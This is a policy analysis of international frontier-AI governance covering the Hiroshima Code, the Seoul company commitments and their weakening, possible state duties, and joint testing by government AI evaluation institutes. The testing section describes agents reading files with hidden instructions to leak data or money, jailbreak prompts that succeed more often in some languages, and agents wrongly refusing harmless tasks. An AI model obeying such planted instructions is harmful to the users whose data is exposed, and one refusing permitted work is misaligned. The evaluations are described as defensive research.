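A country that joins the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group also commits to much less than one that endorses the Code. *Action Plan 2026* (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. The plan consists of voluntary workshops, information sharing and training. Members do not promise to apply any of the Code's 11 actions or to ask their companies to do so.

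Joining also does not allow a country's companies to report. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends whose organizations were ineligible, among them Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, although three of the 13 are EU states that may qualify through the Union. Thailand's foreign ministry is helping to lead the group's workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework, but a Thai company could not submit a report.

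Still, a sponsor could start with the group's members, who already know the Code. With the right invitation, many of them might co-sponsor a resolution. The United Nations Development Programme, which is part of the Partners Community, could explain the text to governments that have never dealt with the OECD.

Support from the G7 is less certain. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the June 2026 Évian summit did not mention the Hiroshima process, although the OECD had launched version 2.0 in Paris less than three weeks earlier. The leaders' discussions of AI focused on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The omission does not withdraw the Code, but other governments could reasonably ask why the Assembly should endorse it when the G7's own leaders did not mention the process behind it.

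### Two ways to write the paragraph

Suppose that Japan decided to sponsor a resolution anyway. To endorse the Code by name, it could propose:

> *Endorses* the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, as published on 30 October 2023, and encourages Member States to invite developers in their territory to apply it and to report publicly each year on how they have done so;

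To restate the testing action without naming the G7, it could propose:

> *Calls upon* Member States to require or encourage developers in their territory to test the most advanced artificial intelligence systems before release, with the help of independent evaluators, for the ability to assist in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks and to copy themselves, and to keep a record of the results;

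Both are hypothetical. The five-property test gives a different profile for each.

| Property | Endorsing the Code by name | Restating the testing action |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Up to 193 states, but governments must accept G7 authorship and "democratic values" | Up to 193 states, with fewer grounds for objection |
| Precision | All 11 actions, with the Code's many qualifiers | One action, three named risks and a point in time, but no pass mark |
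| Legal force | A recommendation to states | A recommendation to states |
| Monitoring | Annual public reports, but most states' developers cannot use the OECD's framework | None |
| Ease of revision | The G7 can revise the Code, but the endorsement covers only the 2023 text | The Assembly must adopt new wording |

The restated paragraph is stricter than the original in one respect. Under action 1, developers attend to the listed risks "as appropriate", but the draft omits that phrase. Negotiators would probably restore it and add a reference to national circumstances, and delegations might delete "require". The main thing left would then be the list of weapons, which would still be an advance because Resolution 78/265 has no such list.

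Endorsing the Code by name preserves far more content, including the security of model weights and the sharing of information about incidents. One weakness, which the table does not show, is that the Code sets no order of priority among its 11 actions. A government could endorse all of them because it cares about watermarking and development, but never raise weapons tests with a developer, and nobody could accuse it of ignoring the resolution.

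Either paragraph would add most in states that host AI developers but have accepted nothing like the Code. Those states are more likely to support the restated paragraph, because they could do so without appearing to join a G7 project.

Japan could also combine the two, treating the Code much as the Assembly treated the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2024. The preamble could take note of the Code by its full title, and an operative paragraph could restate the Code's action on testing. Officials would then know where to find the other ten actions, without states having approved the G7's wording on democracy.

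### Who would monitor a universal code

Even if every UN member endorsed the Code, companies in most of them would be unable to report on it or earn a listing. The OECD Recommendation has 47 adherents and GPAI adds only a few more countries, so organizations in probably no more than about a quarter of UN members are eligible.

The easiest solution would be for the OECD to accept reports from any country that endorses the Code. Bogen and colleagues have already recommended opening the framework to the whole Friends Group. The extra work would be modest, because OECD staff only check eligibility, completeness and links. The Security Council set a partial precedent when it supported the FATF standards while the FATF kept control of them.

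Governments outside the OECD may be unwilling to accept this because they would have no vote on the questions or the rules for delisting, and the OECD could ask their companies for unpublished information. A Chinese or Russian developer is unlikely to give that information to an organization made up mostly of wealthy democracies, even if its government had endorsed the code in the General Assembly.

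Alternatively, the Assembly could ask the UN Secretariat to collect the reports. A small UN office could do the checks the OECD does now. OpenAI and Microsoft might then receive two questionnaires on the same code, and if they answered only one, readers could not compare companies as the framework intends. The UN could avoid this by adopting the OECD's questions and accepting copies of existing reports, but the OECD and its members would still decide what to ask.

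Opening the framework to all states would also put more strain on its weakest feature, which is that the OECD does not verify what companies write. Any real check comes from outsiders who can compare a report with the company's conduct. Researchers and journalists can do this fairly well for a developer in California, where former employees talk and courts release documents, but it is much harder in countries where criticizing a leading company is risky. Bogen and colleagues recommended that reports identify which parts an independent auditor had reviewed, who the auditor was and what it found. A universal version would need this much more than the G7's own, since otherwise a company that outsiders had examined closely would be listed in the same way as one that nobody could examine.

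## Turning company promises into obligations of states

Under the Hiroshima Code, each developer judges for itself when a model is too dangerous to release. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to set that risk limit in advance, publish it, and stop if they could not keep a model within it. This is the firmest promise in any small-group text on frontier AI. But companies made it, and the United Nations can place duties only on states.

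### What the companies promised

AGORA's copy of the Seoul text has eight numbered paragraphs. Each company had to publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company sets thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples. It also has to monitor how close its models come to the thresholds and describe what it will do if a model crosses one. The promise to stop applies only when no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

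Governments have a small part in this. A company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered, may advise on thresholds and receive details that the company keeps from the public. Thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". This gives the UN an opening, because if the home governments joined a treaty with limits on AI risk, the companies would already have promised to respect those limits. A General Assembly resolution probably would not count, because states do not become parties to resolutions.

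Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, and four joined later. When the British government updated the list on 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) noted that it included more Chinese companies. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories had published a framework.

| Headquarters | Had published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
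| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| China | | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul text, but they were among 17 companies that adopted a set of safety commitments in December 2024 through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also lists Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, SenseTime and China Mobile among the first signatories. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both texts.

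The Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, have specialists attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limitations and study frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the list closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. That is fair for testing and transparency, but the list omits the central Seoul promise. The companies agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", without calling any risk intolerable or promising to stop. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to signal that it would not overregulate AI. He adds that the Seoul organizers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the companies' absence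 did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

### How well companies have kept their word

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, yet eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not kept it ten months after the deadline. The deadline did have some effect, since companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. But METR counted twelve frameworks in March and the same number in December.

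Trackers do not always agree even on whether a company has published a safety framework. *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a sheet from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recorded a published framework for Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. METR listed none a month later. The institute itself found none in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

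A published framework may also promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

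Thresholds are central to the Seoul text, but every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also left major decisions to their own discretion, for example by saying they "may consider" a pause. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Companies did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model goes ahead.

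These scores rate documents against a demanding standard that the researchers chose. An AI company with a few years of experience will naturally compare poorly with a nuclear operator. The 54% figure is more damaging than the comparison with nuclear power because it is based entirely on promises that other AI companies had already made.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether companies keep such promises. It examined an earlier set of eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight, almost item for item, as "current best practices", so the study also covers part of the Seoul text.

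The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some of the 16 companies barely develop models. The study therefore shows that, for about half of what the companies promised, an outsider who searched hundreds of documents could not confirm that they had kept their word, but it cannot establish that they broke it.

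The *AI Safety Index* covers both conduct and paperwork. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, although the fourth Seoul paragraph requires one. The institute's own campaigning is a reason to treat the letter grades with some care, but readers can check findings such as the one about xAI against the companies' published policies.

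### A pledge that its author can rewrite

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced the binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, these recommendations include the decision to consider a pause, and Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following them unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

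The text of the Seoul commitments gives Anthropic a good defence against the charge that it broke them. The signatories agreed that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided that they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company can withdraw even that promise if it publishes its reasons. A critic could reply that a company cannot achieve the stated outcome of managing severe risk effectively after giving up the option of stopping, and no one has the authority to settle the question.

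The *AI Safety Index* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's framework still received the best grade after the revision. The company has kept rewriting the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, four of them later than 3.0.

Companies are understandably reluctant to pause alone, because a developer that does so bears all the losses, and the world may be no safer if its rivals carry on. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute summarizes their conditions as requiring several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on identical and verifiable terms. The companies did not specify what would trigger a pause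 or who would judge it. Only governments could plausibly meet those conditions, which is the best argument for turning the promise into a duty of states.

### Six home states and 187 others

The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in six countries. If those six governments accepted a duty to enforce the promises, their enforcement would cover every signatory. The other 187 UN members have no signatory to supervise, and most have no frontier developer.

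Turning company promises into obligations of states would leave nearly all of the enforcement to a few governments, while governments with nothing to enforce would hold nearly all of the votes at the United Nations.

The Seoul definition of a home government is also too narrow for a UN text, because it covers only the state where a company has its headquarters. A company with headquarters in California can train its models in the Gulf, and if it publishes a model's weights, a user in any country can download the model and remove its safeguards. A UN duty should therefore also cover the states where companies train and release their models.

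### Three ways to write the duty

The stopping promise in paragraph IV is the hardest Seoul commitment to turn into an obligation of states, so it is a good test case. The three drafts below are hypothetical and would bind states only in a treaty or a Security Council decision under Chapter VII. The General Assembly could recommend any of them by replacing "shall" with a call on states to act.

**A duty of conduct** obliges a state to make a proper effort:

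> Each State shall take all reasonable steps, by law and by effective supervision, to prevent developers in its territory from building or releasing an advanced AI model whose risks they cannot keep within limits they have published in advance;

International law does not normally hold a state responsible for what a private company does, but it can hold the state responsible for its own carelessness, under a standard called due diligence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters, although the court never established who had laid them. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the court explained that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance, including against private operators.

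Every UN member would owe the duty, but what counts as reasonable depends on a state's means and on the danger in its territory. The United States would need a law, an agency to enforce it and staff who understand the models. A state with no developers could probably comply by passing a short law that applies to any who arrive and having some way to detect their arrival.

Anyone can check whether a government has passed a law, but outsiders have a much harder time judging whether officials enforce it. Other states may not discover a failure to enforce it until a model has caused harm. The promise also becomes weaker when a state makes it. A company that signed at Seoul promised not to release a dangerous model, whereas a state would promise to try to prevent the release, and could keep that promise even if the company released the model anyway.

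**A duty of result** removes that excuse:

> Each State shall ensure that no one in its territory builds or releases an AI model that exceeds the limits of risk set out in the annex;

A state would breach this duty whenever a model crossed the line, even if its officials had tried hard to prevent it. But someone has to write the annex. At Seoul, 27 states and the European Union, without China, aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published on the OECD's AI site, describes the expert survey, public consultation and meeting of specialists in Paris that followed. This work is useful preparation, but it is still far from producing a number that a government could enforce.

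Negotiators could set a limit on the computing power used to train a model, which officials can estimate more easily than the model's ability to help make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why computing power is only a proxy for risk. Models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous. A limit would therefore stop some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that developers had trained more efficiently.

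Checking compliance would be the most intrusive part. Inspectors would have to test models before release, and the United States and China would have to either admit foreign inspectors or trust each other's results. A state with no AI developers would comply from the first day without doing anything. But it would be in breach if someone in its territory altered a downloaded model so that it crossed the limit, and its government might well never find out.

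Governments can stop a particular model when they want to. According to the *AI Safety Index*, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, in an export-control directive citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. But the department acted under national powers, with no internationally agreed threshold to apply. A duty of result would oblige a government to act the same way when an outside standard required it, even against a company it wanted to protect.

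**A duty to report** asks for the least:

> Each State shall report every year to the Secretary-General on the limits of risk that developers in its territory have published, on any model that has reached them, and on what the developer and the government then did;

Companies have already promised to give their home governments more detail than they give the public, so the six home states should have information to draw on. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a developer could supply: the dates of a training run, the expected computing power, a description of the data, the expected capabilities, plans for monitoring risk and the location of the computing cluster. Governments would keep much of this secret from one another, so the draft's questions cover only published limits, breaches and responses.

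Researchers could compare each report with the companies' own frameworks and spot omissions, but they would struggle to find a breach that both the company and its government had concealed. Most states would need only one line to report that they have no developer. This takes little effort and has some value, because a government that has told the UN it has no developer will find it awkward if one is later found there.

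A full public report would be particularly difficult for the United States because it might reveal the results of a classified process. Officials use that process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" under an executive order of 2 June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. China could start from its existing register of generative AI services, which listed 302 by the end of 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, under rules that resemble licensing. Officials check those services for prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so they would have to add questions about weapons and loss of control.

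The duty to report is the most likely of the three to win wide acceptance. States could sensibly combine it with a duty of conduct, because the reports would give other states some evidence of effort. A duty of result is unlikely to win acceptance until governments agree on what the annex should contain.

### Laws that already make the conversion

Legislators have shown they can turn a voluntary framework into a legal duty on companies. In the European Union, the AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Because the Act covers 27 member states, it is the closest existing model for a duty across many states, although the UN has no equivalent of the European Commission to enforce such a duty.

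California chose a lighter method in its law SB 53. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework says the company "may consider" a pause, a violation would be very hard to prove.

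New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of the California and New York laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as a baseline for what companies must do. These laws can also matter at the UN because international law treats the United States as a single state. The federal government could cite them as part of its effort under a duty of conduct, even if Congress had passed nothing.

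In China, according to Singer, the same industry alliance wrote recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The companies' commitments of December 2024 could follow this precedent. A state duty might even suit Chinese developers better than a voluntary promise, since the reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* complained that several of them defer entirely to government guidance.

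Some evidence suggests that these laws change behaviour. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, but that four of the five had also weakened their pause pledges. This is roughly what one would expect from the European and Californian rules, which require a company to have a framework and give some force to its contents, but let the company decide how much risk is too much. Legislators have made the promise to publish a legal obligation, but have so far left companies largely free to decide whether to stop.

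The US federal government has preferred voluntary promises. The June order lets developers give officials up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) noted.

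The accord addresses real gaps. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had nothing on internal audit, and only three companies had meaningful oversight of risk by a board committee or its equivalent. All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments, which Nvidia joined after the summit, and all except xAI had also made the 2023 White House commitments. The accord is therefore another voluntary promise, with stronger internal controls but still no penalty for withdrawing. For a UN sponsor, it is most useful as evidence of what these companies consider feasible.

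### Whether law would freeze an immature practice

The main objection to conversion is that nobody yet knows how to manage these risks well. A law that requires today's methods may oblige companies to keep using them after better ones appear, and a UN text would be even slower to revise. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its commitments in about three years. At least some of those revisions presumably reflected what the company had learned, and a treaty that fixed the first version would have blocked them.

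The objection is much stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best practices of all twelve companies, the result scored 75% on governance, which covers who makes, challenges and audits decisions, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. Governments could therefore require a responsible executive, an independent audit and public reasons for every change without freezing much that is likely to improve. A numerical limit on biological or cyber risk would be far more likely to go out of date.

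A duty of result would fix the standard at whatever negotiators put in the annex, unless they also gave some body the power to amend it. Under a duty of conduct, the standard rises as practice improves, because a precaution that was unusual in 2024 may be the minimum expected by 2028. But a duty of conduct is also vaguer, so governments and companies cannot be sure in advance what will count as enough.

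Delay also has a drawback, because companies have used their freedom to revise commitments both to learn and to drop promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily distinguish the two when a company publishes no record of changes and reasons. States could be obliged to make developers announce any lowering of a threshold, with reasons, some weeks before it takes effect. This would not have prevented Anthropic's revision of February 2026, but it would have given governments time to object while the old pledge was still in force.

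## Spreading safety institutes' testing practices beyond their network

A government can't supervise AI developers unless its officials can test a model, or at least judge someone else's tests. The government testing bodies in the Network work on this together, and the General Assembly could vote on their written guidance. But a vote wouldn't give states the trained staff, computing power, access to models and credibility they need to carry the guidance out.

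Even large states take a long time to build safety institutes. India's IT ministry announced one in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. Germany's National Security Council decided to create one in June 2026. Three months later, in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) wrote that many questions remained about what it could accomplish, and stressed its mandate and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. Australia already has an institute, but it drew on researchers from five outside organizations for a single joint exercise, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

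### Ten members and a change of name

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that they signed a mission statement with four aims: research, shared testing practices, common ways to interpret results, and inclusion, which meant sharing information and tools so that more countries could take part. The members have therefore promised from the start to spread their practices, but two years later the Network still has ten members.

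According to slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute, members had still not settled who should chair the network between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July. When they met in San Diego in December, they dropped "safety" from the network's name and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government presented this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The more technical mandate probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The US standards agency, NIST, itself published the members' agreed principles in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

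The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document. They plan to work on AI agents next, according to UK AISI, the institute that coordinates the Network.

### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint exercises, all of them more concerned with how to test than with which model is safe.

| | Llama exercise, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
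|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models: two for fraud and data leaks, two for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | About 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, plus two cybersecurity benchmarks |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and United Kingdom |

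In the Llama exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. The US institute measured 96.4% correct answers and Singapore 89.9%. The teams then compared their code and the model's transcripts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, so the gap had come almost entirely from the testing software.

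On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the British team measured 73.3%, Singapore 77.5% and the United States 82.7%. Nobody had made an error this time, but the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. If a law had required a score of 80%, the same model would have passed only in the United States.

The multilingual exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested whether two models' safeguards hold outside English. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. Safeguards were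 weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's responses to these prompts were acceptable.

The researchers also had a third model grade the answers, because automatic grading is much cheaper than paying people. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

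Some problems came from translation and local law. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts about misuse no longer made sense. The results are only indicative because the team did one run per language and had few reviewers, but such problems are hard to find without people who know the place.

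In the agent exercise, testers gave models tools, such as access to files or email, and observed how the models used them. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others seemed harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the testers simulated all the tools, which made the exercise less realistic but kept the agents from doing real damage.

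In the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The better model passed about 57% in its best language and the weaker one about 35%. Agents could fail by acting dangerously, by refusing a harmless request or, in one type of task, by not managing to use their tools, so the pass rates don't measure safety alone. The two models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers on roughly 23% and 28% of tasks.

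In the cybersecurity tests, software faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the agents may have been more capable than their scores suggested. Underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them, because officials could wrongly conclude that the model poses no threat.

None of the exercises tested for loss of control or for whether a model would help with biological weapons. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise after July 2025. Members have learned a good deal about testing methods together but have published little joint work on the worst risks.

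### Who runs the models

Adan and colleagues also recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. The researchers found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model.

Kenya's staff wrote ten of the 158 original tasks in the fraud and data-leak part of the agent exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and translated and reviewed the Kiswahili material. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Automatic grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff, who were best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the grader.

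The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this role or had no alternative, though Canada's case suggests that national wealth isn't the whole explanation. If the Network admitted more countries in the same way, most of them would translate and review for a handful of institutes. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

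### What members agree on

Members have agreed on eight principles, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Report methods and choices so that others can repeat the test.
- Choose settings that fit the purpose, such as a model's best possible performance or its ordinary use.
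- Check the quality of the work, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- State the uncertainty and make tests realistic enough to apply outside the laboratory.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

They have not settled whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish, how uniform reports should be, or how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, instead of the model alone.

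Few governments would object to any of the eight principles, so the General Assembly could probably endorse them by consensus. It would gain little from this, because a state that tests nothing already complies with all of them. The Network's July 2026 guidance has more practical value. It covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings make two tests comparable, how to draw out a model's full ability and which logs testers should keep. The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, wrote it for outside evaluators who serve businesses and governments, including those in non-member countries (NAAIMES, 2026).

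The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which a model often does the scoring, as the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains. This method will be the most practical for a country with few specialists, but the Network's own exercises suggest that it may work worst in that country's languages. French officials advise institutes with little money to work out which decision a test would inform, and to begin with a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

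### How far each layer can spread

Testing has four layers, and a state that wants to take up the practice needs something different for each.

| Layer | What a new participant needs | Could it be universal? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and methods | Trained staff, some computing power and published guidance | Yes |
| Shared results | Publication, and confidence in whoever ran the test | Mostly, for models already released |
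| Access to models before release | The developer's consent and, in practice, its home government's | Only if home states allow or require it |
| Tests on classified or dangerous matters | Cleared staff, secure sites and another state's trust | No |

Methods are the easiest part of testing to share. Singapore published its testing software and the multilingual datasets, and anyone can download the models used in that exercise. A single study can also require little computing time. Adan and colleagues describe a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda that needed about 20 hours on high-end processors. But all twelve African projects they examined depended on temporary grants, credits or partnerships, and none had a standing team with its own computing power and several years of funding.

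The General Assembly could use its budget to fund a few regional testing centres. Many governments care most about capacity-building, so a resolution funding these centres would probably attract more votes than one asking states to adopt the Network's guidance, and it would do more to spread the practice.

Results could spread almost as widely for models already on the market, since any institute can publish its findings and others can repeat the test. The UN's Scientific Panel could also draw on these findings. Trusting the results is harder than sharing them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to generalise results much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. A government that receives a favourable report from another country's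 institute therefore has to trust both the institute and a young science.

### Access depends on companies and their home governments

Testing a model before release can still change the developer's decision, but outsiders need the developer's permission to do it. Governments have mostly obtained that permission through voluntary agreements with individual companies. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the focus as national security, especially cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

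Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added another arrangement, under which the government gets 30 days of voluntary early access to frontier models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models the arrangement covers. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that security agencies lead the classified benchmarking and that the government may extend early access to "trusted partners" it chooses.

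CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consultative role. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new assessments may build on CAISI's work, but Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the two would connect or run in parallel. The Network's other members therefore can't be sure that their American counterpart will see the most important results.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or even say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model. Other states can't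 adopt a method they aren't allowed to read, though officials have some reason for secrecy, since developers can prepare for a published test and publication may help attackers.

A safety institute's access to unreleased models can be fragile, as the United Kingdom found in 2026. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the UK institute new models before release, then reversed its position. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the request had led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, and that the October reversal followed lobbying by the UK's AI minister.

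The United Kingdom coordinates the Network, is a close US ally and has one of the most capable institutes in the world. If it can lose access at Washington's request, a state with none of these advantages can hardly rely on a General Assembly resolution to obtain it. The companies' home states would have to agree to allow foreign institutes access, perhaps as part of a treaty duty to supervise developers.

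Even an evaluator with access may not be free to report what it finds. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly cut parts of their text.

### Standards bodies as a way out of the club

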